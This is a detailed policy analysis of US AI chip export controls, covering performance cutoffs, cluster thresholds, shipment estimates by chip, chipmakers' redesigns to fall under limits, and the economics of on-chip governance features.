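Nvidia's conduct supports his view, at least for location checks on customers who cooperate. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia will require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, which will help US government auditors confirm which chips those companies have and where, and Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. Nvidia announced this three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, and it did not give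 a start date or the precise method for checking locations during audits (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026).

The association's word "untested" is still partly accurate, because monitoring 100,000 GPUs for owners who want to keep track of them is a different task from catching an owner who wants to deceive the software. The program runs on the customer's own servers, and a smuggler can remove it. A missing report would be suspicious, but investigators would have to distinguish a stolen chip from one that is broken or disconnected. The June text allows for this by giving companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before any report is due.

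Fleet Intelligence also covers a different set of chips from the bill. TecnoAndroid lists the Hopper generation (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin as compatible. The older A100 and A30 are not on that list, but 3A090 covers them. If Congress passes the June text and owners export or transfer these older chips after the requirement takes effect, either Nvidia would have to extend its software to them or Commerce would have to accept audits for them. The industry's feasibility argument is stronger for these chips than for the products Nvidia now promotes.

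Some customers may welcome the checks if that makes licences easier to get. Both versions of the bill call for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with suitable mechanisms. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. He also worried that new rules were adding more compliance work for honest buyers who had already passed screening.

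Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter measure in 2027, which would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it could operate. This operating licence, described earlier, would require much more of the chip than a location check. Nvidia's reported assurance to Foster concerned the Chip Security Act, so it is not evidence that Nvidia could build such a system.

### Every chip above a line, or only some buyers' chips

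Aarne and Petrie contrast targeted deployment, which depends on the buyer or use, with comprehensive deployment, which puts governance features on all chips above a performance line. Under comprehensive deployment, a hospital's H200 has the same features as an AI developer's and keeps them if it is resold. Targeted deployment exempts the hospital but requires the seller to know who the customer is and how they will use the chip.

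The Chip Security Act combines comprehensive and targeted approaches. Its performance cutoff is comprehensive for data-centre exports, but the bill does not cover chips in the United States and lets the Commerce Department vary the mechanism by region and company. Nvidia's own rule is more targeted because it applies to one type of business outside the United States. It does not cover an H200 owned by a foreign university, but the Act could.

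Targeted rules are easier to evade than comprehensive ones. A smuggler can try to avoid the neocloud rule by posing as a manufacturer with its own data centre, and Nvidia would need to check that claim. To avoid a comprehensive rule, the smuggler has to defeat the governance feature or find a chip below the performance cutoff.

Aarne and Petrie defend comprehensive deployment against the objection that no threshold is perfect. They say smuggling replaced legal workarounds after October 2023, and they take this as a sign that a somewhat imperfect definition can still work. The history supports this only in part, because legal redesign evidently continued alongside smuggling. Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 rule and sold it legally in China in large numbers. When the US government began requiring licences for it in 2025, Nvidia expected up to $5.5 billion in charges for H20 inventory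 and purchase commitments, according to PC Gamer.

A defender of the 2023 definition can answer that redesigning a chip to avoid the rule now meant losing much more performance. The A800 kept all of the A100's arithmetic speed under the 2022 rule, whereas the H20 has about 15% of the H200's TPP. That is a large loss for training, and it helps explain why some buyers risked smuggling instead. But the amount of smuggling is disputed. If Nvidia is right that diversion has been tiny, then few evaders made the switch to smuggling that Aarne and Petrie describe, although Nvidia is not a neutral source on this.

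According to the Reuters explainer, some Chinese companies also rented computing power from overseas data centres equipped with Nvidia chips, which required neither smuggling nor a redesigned chip. A location check would not flag this, because every chip would be where its export licence required. Changing the performance threshold would not reveal the rental either.

The argument is even weaker when the cutoff determines which chips must carry a feature. A sales ban denies a Chinese developer the H200 altogether, so smuggling one may be worth the risk. Under a feature rule, any eligible buyer can get an H200 with the mechanism installed, and only a buyer who wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to look elsewhere. That buyer can lawfully order weaker chips that fall below the cutoff. Experience since 2023 suggests that buyers who need speed will resist using weaker chips, but it provides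 little evidence about buyers who would accept a slower cluster in exchange for secrecy.

### Cutoffs that count the cluster

A cluster cutoff adds up the capacity of chips used together, so enough weak chips can cross it. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty with such a cutoff. It would require governments to bring every cluster with more than 16 H100 equivalents into declared facilities open to monitoring. One H100 equivalent is the processing speed of a single H100, a TPP of about 15,840.

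In November 2026, BIS adopted a cluster cutoff for rented computing. Exporters need a licence to send covered chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). That is about 760 H200s, which would take around four years of running continuously at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order.

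The number of chips needed to reach each line depends on their TPP:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Covered by 3A090? | Chips equal to 16 H100s | Chips equal to 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | No | 127 | 6,000 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No | 107 | 5,070 |
| A100 | 4,992 | Yes | 51 | 2,400 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Yes | 16 | 760 |
| B300 | 60,000 | Yes | 4 | 200 |

A rule that counted all these chips would remove much of the benefit of staying just under a chip cutoff. A buyer who replaced 16 H100s with 107 H20s would have the same score and pay more for electricity. The rule would impose no duties on a laboratory with two H200s, although a comprehensive chip rule would cover both chips.

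The BIS rule is narrower. It adds a threshold for clusters but keeps the one for chips, so its licence requirement applies only to chips that already fall under 3A090 and its companion entries. A data centre that bought only H20s would need no licence under this provision, however many it had.

When a rule counts clusters, much of the work of applying it happens at the data centre rather than the factory. A chipmaker can calculate TPP from a design, but a cluster's size can change whenever its owner buys more servers or connects another building. BIS counts linked data centres together if their networks let them operate as a single pool. Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, and if the operator can't or won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of the prohibited use. The type of use also matters, since computing provided exclusively for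 commercial recommender systems (software that ranks or suggests products and content) does not need a licence if the parties file a report.

Inspectors must also be able to find the clusters, which gets harder as the line falls. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, so their owner needs a large building and a large grid connection. The 760 H200s at the BIS line draw about half a megawatt. Sixteen H100s draw 11 kilowatts and fit in two standard servers, which could sit in an ordinary office. To enforce a line that low, a government would need records of where individual chips are, or features on the chips that let it check their location. It would still need a chip cutoff to decide which chips to record.

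## How much AI computing power lies below a given cutoff?

A cutoff at a TPP of 4,800 would leave out about 5% of the processing capacity that the largest chip designers shipped between 2022 and late 2025. A cutoff at 21,000 would leave out 57%. To calculate such a share, multiply the number of units shipped of each chip model by that model's TPP, add up the results for the models under the line, and divide by the total for all models:

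Share below the cutoff = (units × TPP, summed over models under the cutoff) ÷ (units × TPP, summed over all models)

Nvidia shipped about 1.5 million H20s, for example, each with a TPP of 2,368. Their combined TPP is 3.5 billion, out of 294 billion for all the chips in the table below. A cutoff that missed only the H20 would leave out 1.2% of shipped compute.

### Shipments by model

Chipmakers seldom publish unit sales, so all such figures are estimates. The most detailed public estimates are in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute uses comments from earnings calls to split Nvidia's and AMD's revenue among their chips, then divides each chip's share by its estimated selling price. For Google, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, and estimates a price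 per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's margin. Amazon has disclosed how many of its Trainium2 chips it has installed. For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates.

Multiplying the units that Epoch AI lists for each chip by TPP gives this distribution. TPP scores come from the makers' peak speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Units shipped (millions) | Total TPP (billions) | Share of total TPP |
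|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 1.50 | 3.5 | 1.2% |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | 3,040 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0% |
| Google TPU v5e | 3,144 | 2.36 | 7.4 | 2.5% |
| Google TPU v4i and v4 | 2,208 and 4,400 | 0.29 | 1.2 | 0.4% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 1.02 | 5.1 | 1.7% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 5,500 | 0.60 | 3.3 | 1.1% |
| AMD MI250X; Google TPU v5p | 6,128; 7,344 | 0.71 | 5.2 | 1.8% |
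| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,672 | 1.40 | 14.9 | 5.1% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,200 | 0.65 | 7.9 | 2.7% |
| Google TPU v6e | 14,688 | 2.26 | 33.3 | 11.3% |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800; AMD MI300A | 15,832; 15,688 | 4.54 | 71.8 | 24.4% |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 20,920 | 0.58 | 12.2 | 4.1% |
| Google TPU v7; AMD MI350X and MI355X | 36,900 or more | 0.13 | 5.0 | 1.7% |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 1.60 | 64.1 | 21.8% |
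| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 0.94 | 56.2 | 19.1% |

The Nvidia and Google figures run from 2022 to about the end of October 2025, while those for the other companies start in 2024. Epoch's unit, the H100 equivalent, counts only 8-bit operations, whereas the B300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed. In Epoch's unit, the share of computing power at or above the 21,000 cutoff would be 39% instead of 43%.

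Most of Epoch's 90% intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025, while Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Nvidia's Blackwell figure would raise the share at or above 21,000 from 43% to about 47%. Epoch's estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 had a larger error. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute cut it from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon published its own number. The table uses the lower figure, and using the old one would reduce the share at or above 15,000 from 71% to 68%.

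Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), and Epoch mostly follows SemiAnalysis. The difference is only about 2% of the world total. Huawei's performance figures are also uncertain. Versions of the 910B range from 280 to 400 teraflops at 16 bits, or a TPP of 4,480 to 6,400, so some may fall below a cutoff of 4,800. Reports on the Siyuan 590, from the smaller Chinese designer Cambricon, imply a TPP of 4,096, 4,493 or 5,520. A regulator would have to determine which figure is right before deciding whether the chip was covered.

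### Shares at four cutoffs

The TPP cutoffs of 1,600 and 4,800 come from 3A090, and 21,000 is the ceiling in the January 2026 policy on sales to China. A cutoff of 15,000 would be just below the H100's TPP.

| Cutoff (TPP) | Share of chips at or above it | Share of TPP | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4,800 | 74% | 95% | about 86% |
| 15,000 | 40% | 71% | about 62% |
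| 21,000 | 14% | 43% | about 33% |

The columns differ because a newer chip does far more arithmetic than an old one but still counts as one chip. The first column matters to a company or customs office that must handle each unit. TPP is the better guide for training, but memory bandwidth matters more for running models for a few users at a time. The H20 makes up 1.2% of shipped TPP but about 9% of shipped memory bandwidth.

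Small changes to a cutoff can have large effects, because shipped compute is concentrated at a few performance levels. Lowering the cutoff from 15,000 to 14,500 would bring in Google's TPU v6e and raise the covered share of TPP from 71% to 82%. Raising it from 15,000 to 16,000 would exclude the H100 and H200 and reduce the share to 47%. Any cutoff between 21,000 and 36,000 covers the same share. A legislator who chose a round number between 14,500 and 16,000 without checking the product list could easily miss a quarter of the world's AI compute.

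The 5% of TPP below 4,800 still equals about 960,000 H200s, or roughly three times the capacity of the largest AI data centre in June 2025, which Epoch AI put at 300,000 H100 equivalents. But an outside buyer could not have ordered most of it. Nearly half is Google's TPU v5e, and Epoch presumes that Google owned all the TPUs it made in this period. Amazon likewise keeps its chips and rents them out. Of the tracked chips below 4,800, only the H20 was on general sale, and only in China.

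3A090 also covers more than a simple cutoff at 4,800 would, because its density test includes the TPU v4 and v5e and almost certainly Amazon's older chips. If Amazon's chips are included, the H20 is the only significant chip tracked by Epoch that 3A090 misses, so requiring governance features on every chip that meets 3A090's criteria would cover almost 99% of tracked compute.

Epoch's data somewhat understate the share of computing power below the cutoff, because Epoch follows flagship products. It counts no sales of the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia data-centre card, although one analyst forecast $2–3 billion in L40 sales for 2023. It also omits the hundreds of thousands of in-house chips that Meta has deployed, most of which have a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch thinks the AI chip families it leaves out hold less than 10% of the world's AI computing power in total. If they held the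 full 10% and all scored under 4,800, the share below that line would rise from 5% to about 15%. The real figure is probably much closer to 5%, since some of the missing chips, such as Intel's Gaudi 3, are about as fast as an H100 on paper.

### How the distribution has moved since 2023

New compute has shifted quickly towards the fastest chips. The table divides each year's shipments by TPP.

| TPP of chip | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
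|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4,800 | 16% | 12% | 1% |
| 4,800 to below 15,000 | 7% | 16% | 27% |
| 15,000 to below 21,000 | 76% | 62% | 9% |
| 21,000 or more | 0% | 10% | 63% |

The 2023 column covers only Nvidia and Google, but restricting the other years to those two companies gives much the same trend. Chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more did not exist in volume until Nvidia began shipping the B200 at the end of 2024, and a year later they made up most of what the industry sold. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems alone accounted for about 73% of new TPP, based on Epoch AI's spending and performance figures for each chip.

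The share below 4,800 fell from 16% to 1% because Google replaced the TPU v5e with the v6e, which is more than four times as fast, and the US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. The middle band grew because developers buy or rent large numbers of Google's v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, current products that both score under 15,000. A low per-chip score is therefore not a reliable sign that a chip is old or unimportant.

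Older chips remain in the total, but newer ones soon provide more of the computing power. Epoch AI earlier estimated that Nvidia's Hopper generation held 77% of the computing power of all the company's AI chips, and in the data to October 2025 its share is about 37%. Sales have kept growing since then, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If 2026 sales were 2.5 times those of 2025 and divided among the bands in the same way, chips of 21,000 or more would account for about 55% of all shipped compute by the end of 2026, and chips below 4,800 for between 2% and 3%.

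The true shift is probably larger. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the capacity of 2 million H100s. The average TPU shipped was therefore about two and a half times as fast as an H100, which puts it far above 21,000. That quarter's shipments had about two-thirds the capacity of all the TPUs Epoch lists from late 2022 to October 2025.

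### Gaming cards, laptops and phones

Every chip that Epoch tracks scores at least 1,600 TPP, but a cutoff there would not necessarily cover everything, because Epoch does not count gaming cards, laptops or phones. Epoch argues that these matter little, partly because data centres bring in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue. However, a gaming card delivers several times more TPP per dollar than a data-centre chip, so revenue understates gaming cards' share of peak speed.

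Nvidia reported about $43 billion of gaming revenue from February 2022 to October 2025. If it received an average of $350 per graphics chip, it sold about 123 million. The RTX 4060, a popular mid-range card, has a TPP of 968, so 1,000 is a plausible average. The rough estimate below also uses annual sales of about 1.2 billion phones and 250 million personal computers, with an average TPP of 100. A recent iPhone has a TPP of around 280, but most phones are much cheaper and slower.

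| Device | Sold over about four years | Assumed average TPP | Total TPP (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia gaming GPUs | 123 million | 1,000 | 123 |
| Personal computers, without separate GPUs | 1 billion | 100 | 100 |
| Phones | 4.8 billion | 100 | 480 |
| Tracked AI chips | 20 million | 15,000 | 294 |

The total for consumer devices could be off by a factor of two in either direction, but their combined peak speed probably exceeds that of all the tracked AI chips. Taken literally, this would mean that a cutoff at 1,600 misses about 70% of the world's computing power.

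Almost none of the computing power in phones could help train a large model. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, to hold the parameter, its latest correction and some running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.12 terabytes, which is the entire memory of 140 phones with 8 gigabytes each. Those phones would have to exchange intermediate results over mobile networks at every training step. Phones also overheat if they run at peak speed for long, and their AI circuits are usually built to run models that have already been trained.

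Who owns the chips also matters. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in April 2020, during a surge of public interest in Covid research. That is roughly the combined 16-bit speed of 2,400 H100s. Protein simulation is much easier to spread across many computers than AI training, however, because each volunteer's computer could work on its own piece of the problem for hours without exchanging data with the others.

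Gaming cards are the exception, because one buyer can order thousands and put them in a single building. The best of them also score well above the average used here. An RTX 4090 scores about 5,285, slightly more than an A100.

### Matching an H200 with weaker chips

On paper, 9.9 chips with a TPP of 1,599 match one H200 (15,832 ÷ 1,599). IFP, a US think tank, likewise describes the H100 and H200 as exceeding the export-control threshold almost tenfold. A buyer would need 990,000 of the weaker chips to match a frontier cluster of 100,000 H200s.

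Real chips outside 3A090 give a better idea of the power this would take:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Number that matches one H200 | Their combined maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 1 | 700 watts |
| H20 | 2,368 | 6.7 | 2,670 watts |
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 7.9 | 2,370 watts |
| T4 (2018) | 1,040 | 15.2 | 1,070 watts |

The chips in a cluster of H20s equal to 100,000 H200s would draw about 267 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H200s. Epoch says a data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips, so the total difference would be nearly 400 megawatts. The H20s would also cost more. At Epoch's prices, the 6.7 H20s needed to match one H200 cost about $80,000, while one H100 or H200 costs $25,000.

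Networking is harder to replace than arithmetic. Developers often split each layer of a language model among all eight H200s in a server, and the chips have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. With the standard method, which passes data around a ring, each of n chips sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the result. If 80 weaker chips replace the eight H200s, that multiple rises from 1.75 to 1.98. Each weaker chip therefore sends slightly more data than an H200 would, although it does only a tenth of the arithmetic. It needs a link at least as fast as the H200's, and the cluster needs ten times as many links.

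Suppose each step on the H200 server takes ten seconds, including 1.5 seconds for these exchanges over links of 900 gigabytes per second. If the weak chips are connected only through ordinary expansion slots at 64 gigabytes per second, the exchanges take about 24 seconds. The arithmetic still takes 8.5 seconds, so the whole step takes over 32 seconds and the buyer needs about 32 weak chips for each H200 instead of ten. However, 3A090 has had no link-speed test since 2023, so a chipmaker could lawfully put fast links on a chip scoring 1,599 and avoid most of this loss, though the system would need much more networking hardware.

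Engineers can also arrange the work so that slow links matter less. In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin and colleagues gave each group of chips several whole layers, so that data crossed the network only between groups. They trained a model with a billion shared parameters on T4s, which have a TPP of 1,040, over connections slower than 200 megabits per second. They also pointed out that as layers get larger, the arithmetic grows faster than the data sent between them, so slow links are less of a handicap for bigger models. This is the most direct evidence that chips with a TPP under 1,600 can train language models together, though the model was far smaller than a frontier model.

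Another approach is to communicate less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips each train their own copy of a model and occasionally exchange updates. They showed that eight groups could exchange updates 500 times less often than usual with no loss of quality. Their largest model had 400 million parameters. A year later, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, at sites on three continents. The GPUs spent 83% of their time computing, or 96% when all the sites were in the United States.

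These results are better evidence about slow links between sites than about weak chips, because every INTELLECT-1 site had servers of eight H100s with fast internal connections, and each server could hold the whole model. A site with 16-gigabyte T4s would need at least ten cards to hold the same 10-billion-parameter model and would face the layer-splitting problem again. The run was also small, at about 6 × 10²² operations, or roughly 1/1,700 of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 executive order. Nobody has published a frontier-scale training run on chips below 1,600, so the practical loss at that scale is unknown. For chips with ordinary links, multiplying the paper ratio by two or three seems reasonable, and a larger factor would not be surprising.

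A buyer who stays below the cutoff loses less as the cutoff rises. With a cutoff of 21,000 TPP, the buyer could use AMD's MI300X, which scores 20,920 and has fast links and more memory than an H200. Two MI300Xs have slightly more TPP than one B200 and draw 1,500 watts instead of 1,200. At Epoch's prices, the pair costs $25,000 and the B200 costs $37,000, although AMD's less mature software might offset some of the savings. With a cutoff of 15,000 TPP, Google's TPU v6e is an even cheaper source of compute. In late 2025 it delivered nearly six times as much TPP per dollar as an H100, but Epoch's price for it is what Google pays its supplier, and an outside customer would pay more.

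## How do chipmakers redesign products to fall under a cutoff?

Chipmakers usually redesign a product by disabling links or arithmetic units in an existing chip until it falls under the cutoff, then selling it under a new name. Nvidia has released such versions for China after each of the three main rounds of US chip controls since 2022. After the first two, it had them in production, or close to it, within about two months.

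### Slower links after August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed, according to the company's filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*. Nvidia had expected $400 million of sales to China that quarter, according to Fortune (2023).

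Nvidia's A800 is an A100 with only eight of its twelve links working. Each link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the total fell from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. Production therefore began at most about two months after the letter, whether Nvidia meant the calendar quarter or its own financial quarter.

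Nvidia had followed with the H800, a version of the H100, by March 2023. Data Center Dynamics put its link speed at around 300 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia declined to give details. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek later published a figure of 400, compared with 900 for the H100. DeepSeek's figure is probably more reliable, because the company trained models on H800s.

Intel responded to the rule similarly. Its Gaudi 2 accelerator has 24 Ethernet ports that each carry 25 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, for a total of exactly 600. In July 2023, Intel launched a version in China with 21 ports, or 525 gigabytes per second. AMD could no longer sell its MI250 to China but believed it could still sell the older MI100 there without a redesign.

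### The H20 and the October 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes the performance density test as a way to "preempt future workarounds". TMTPost reported that, about a week after the announcement, Nvidia disclosed that the licence requirement for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more already applied, although the rule was supposed to start a month later. The requirement ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China.

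*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on 9 November, 23 days after BIS announced the rule, that Nvidia already had samples of three replacement chips, the H20, L20 and L2. Patel, Nishball and Xie had thought the rule closed every conceivable loophole.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* gives the H20's speed as 148 teraflops at 16 bits. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, so its scores under 3A090 are:

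1. TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The 8-bit speed of 296 teraflops gives the same result.
2. Performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91. Wccftech lists 2.9, against 19.4 for the H100.
3. The TPP is below 2,400, so the H20 is outside the two parts of 3A090 that start at 2,400 and 4,800.
4. The density is below 3.2, so the H20 is also outside the two parts that cover denser chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

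The H20 would have scored exactly 2,400 and fallen under 3A090 if its 16-bit speed had been 150 teraflops. It would also have exceeded the density limit if its die had been smaller than 740 square millimetres. 3A090 does cover the older A30, which is slightly faster than the H20 at 16 bits but has memory less than a quarter as fast.

The L20 and L2 appear to use cut-down versions of two smaller dies, the AD102 and AD104, which Nvidia also uses in gaming cards. In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090D, a gaming card with 11% fewer cores than the RTX 4090. Removing those cores lowered the TPP from about 5,285 to about 4,707, just under the 4,800 at which 3A090 begins to cover gaming cards.

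### Memory limits in 2025

The H20 reached the Chinese market in early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for it and for other chips with similar memory or link speeds. AMD had to apply for licences for the MI308, its reduced chip for China, and told investors to expect charges of up to $800 million. Intel had planned two versions of its Gaudi 3 for China, each limited to 450 watts instead of the standard module's 900. The Financial Times reported that Intel told Chinese customers the new limits were 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for links and 1,700 for the two combined. The AI OVERWATCH Act uses the same three numbers.

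Nvidia's next products had slower memory. The RTX 5090D, a gaming card from January 2025, had a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second. In August 2025, Nvidia replaced it with a second version that had 1,344. Reuters reported that the RTX Pro 6000D, a professional card for China, had 1,398, and that large Chinese companies showed little interest in it.

The table shows how closely each product approaches the limit that constrained it most:

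| Redesigned product | Limit | Product's figure | Margin below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | Links, 600 GB/s | 400 | 33% |
| Intel Gaudi 2 for China | Links, 600 GB/s | 525 | 12.5% |
| Nvidia H20 | TPP, 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| Nvidia L20 | Density, 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.9% |
| Nvidia L2 | TPP, 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
| Nvidia RTX 4090D | TPP, 4,800 | 4,707 | 1.9% |
| Nvidia RTX 5090D | TPP, 4,800 | 4,750 | 1.0% |
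| Nvidia RTX 5090D, second version | Memory, 1,400 GB/s | 1,344 | 4.0% |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | Memory, 1,400 GB/s | 1,398 | 0.1% |

Links and memory come in fixed units, which explains some of the larger margins. Nvidia can set arithmetic speed much more finely, and it cut that speed barely more than the rule required.

### Which changes can a buyer undo?

Disabling cores is the most common method, and chipmakers do it even without export controls. The full H100 design has 144 cores, but Nvidia enables only 132 so that it can sell dies with a few defects. Software running on an H20 detects 78 cores. The H20 therefore has 59% of the H100's cores but only 15% of its speed, so Nvidia must also have slowed the matrix units in each remaining core to about a quarter of their normal rate.

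Whether a buyer can turn cores back on depends on how the factory turned them off. Software can't restore a fuse blown inside the chip, but around 2011 many owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 gaming card enabled its disabled cores by loading the firmware of a more expensive model. Chipmakers now sign their firmware cryptographically, which makes this much harder, and nobody has publicly shown an H20 running at an H100's speed.

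The H20 also shows how a chipmaker can use die area to pass a density test. A much smaller die could match the H20's arithmetic speed, but its density would be too high. Keeping the H100's die and leaving most of its arithmetic capacity idle also takes less engineering time. The density test therefore encourages companies to ship large chips with idle circuits, which a skilled buyer would try to reactivate.

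Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit, and no public evidence contradicts this. A buyer can still compensate for the chip's slow links by adding network cards or by writing software that sends less data.

Splitting a product into smaller packages is the easiest change to undo, because the buyer can order more of them. For example, a single-die version of Nvidia's two-die B200 would have a TPP of about 20,000, under the 21,000 ceiling for sales to China. Its memory bandwidth would be half the B200's, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, and lower than that of the H200, which the policy allows. Two of them would provide the computing performance of one B200, with a slower connection between the dies.

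Firmware limits are the least secure way to bring a chip under a cutoff. In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060 gaming card with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The next month Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. By May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had software that restored full speed on most cards with the limiter. The RTX 5090D has as many cores as the standard 5090 but a 29% lower rated speed for AI. Nvidia has not explained how it enforces the lower speed, so outsiders cannot judge how secure the limit is.

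Because TPP relies on the highest speed the maker claims, a firmware limit can lower a chip's score just as much as a blown fuse. A rule requiring governance features would need to be stricter, because a buyer who removed the limit would have a chip that performs above the cutoff without the feature. The limit should therefore be at least as hard to remove as the feature itself.

### What the weaker chips delivered and earned

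DeepSeek has given the most detailed public account of training on redesigned chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s and published the results in December 2024. The training took 2.79 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and leaving out earlier research and experiments.

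DeepSeek's engineers adapted the model and the software to the slow links. They avoided splitting individual layers among GPUs, which would have required constant communication over those links. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the engineers restricted each token to parameters on at most four servers. They also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 cores (15%) for managing communication. H100 users also spend some capacity on communication, so the slower links account for only part of that 15%.

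The H800 run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 executive order. It didn't test the chip at the largest scale, but it showed that skilled engineers could make up for most of the lost link speed. The H20 is harder to train on, because software can't make up for its lower arithmetic speed. But Patel and colleagues estimated that its memory let it run finished language models over 20% faster than the H100.

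Chinese companies bought these products in large quantities. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Epoch AI's estimates of 1.5 million H20s at roughly $12,000 each imply revenue of about $18 billion. In the quarter to April 2025 alone, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement took effect.

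The market has shrunk since then, but Eastland reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from sales of less-advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, and it has stopped selling the licensed H200 there.

### A feature instead of a lost market

Nvidia could sell an H20 for less than half the price of an H200 and still earn more than by selling nothing, which would be its alternative if a sales ban covered the H200. If a rule instead requires a governance feature, the maker can add the feature and sell the full-speed chip to the same customers, so weakening the chip makes sense only if that costs less than adding the feature.

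Suppose a chip sells for $25,000 and has the H200's TPP of 15,832, and the cutoff for requiring governance features is 15,000. To get under the cutoff, the maker would have to cut the chip's speed by 5.3%. If the price falls in proportion, the maker gives up $1,314 per chip, so adding a $500 feature would cost less.

A more expensive feature could reverse the result. Aarne and Petrie use overheads of 5% and 10% of the chip's cost to illustrate what security measures might add. Taking those percentages of the $25,000 price, a 5% feature costs $1,250, slightly less than weakening the chip, while a 10% feature costs $2,500 and makes weakening cheaper. In general, if price is proportional to speed, the maker saves money by weakening any chip whose TPP is below:

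cutoff ÷ (1 − feature cost as a share of price)

With a cutoff of 15,000 TPP, a feature that costs 2% of a chip's price makes it worthwhile to redesign only chips up to about 15,300 TPP. If the feature costs 10%, the range extends to about 16,700 TPP. That range includes the H100 and H200, which account for nearly a quarter of all the TPP shipped between 2022 and late 2025.

That calculation assumes buyers don't care about the feature, and some clearly would. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, after US lawmakers had called for location tracking in advanced chips. Suppose the maker has 100,000 customers for one chip each, and 10,000 of them refuse any chip with the $500 feature:

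| Maker's choice | Cost of features | Revenue given up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer only chips with the feature | $45 million | $250 million | $295 million |
| Weaken every chip to just under 15,000 | $0 | $131 million | $131 million |
| Sell 90,000 with the feature and 10,000 weakened | $45 million | $13 million | $58 million |

The maker does best by selling two versions. The customers who most want to avoid verification then get chips without it and lose only 5% of the speed. Lowering the cutoff to 4,800 doesn't remove the incentive to sell a weakened version. The 10,000 weakened chips would be 70% slower and bring in about $174 million less revenue, but losing those customers entirely would cost the maker $250 million. The lower cutoff makes the weakened version much less useful, since a buyer would need more than three to match one full-speed chip.

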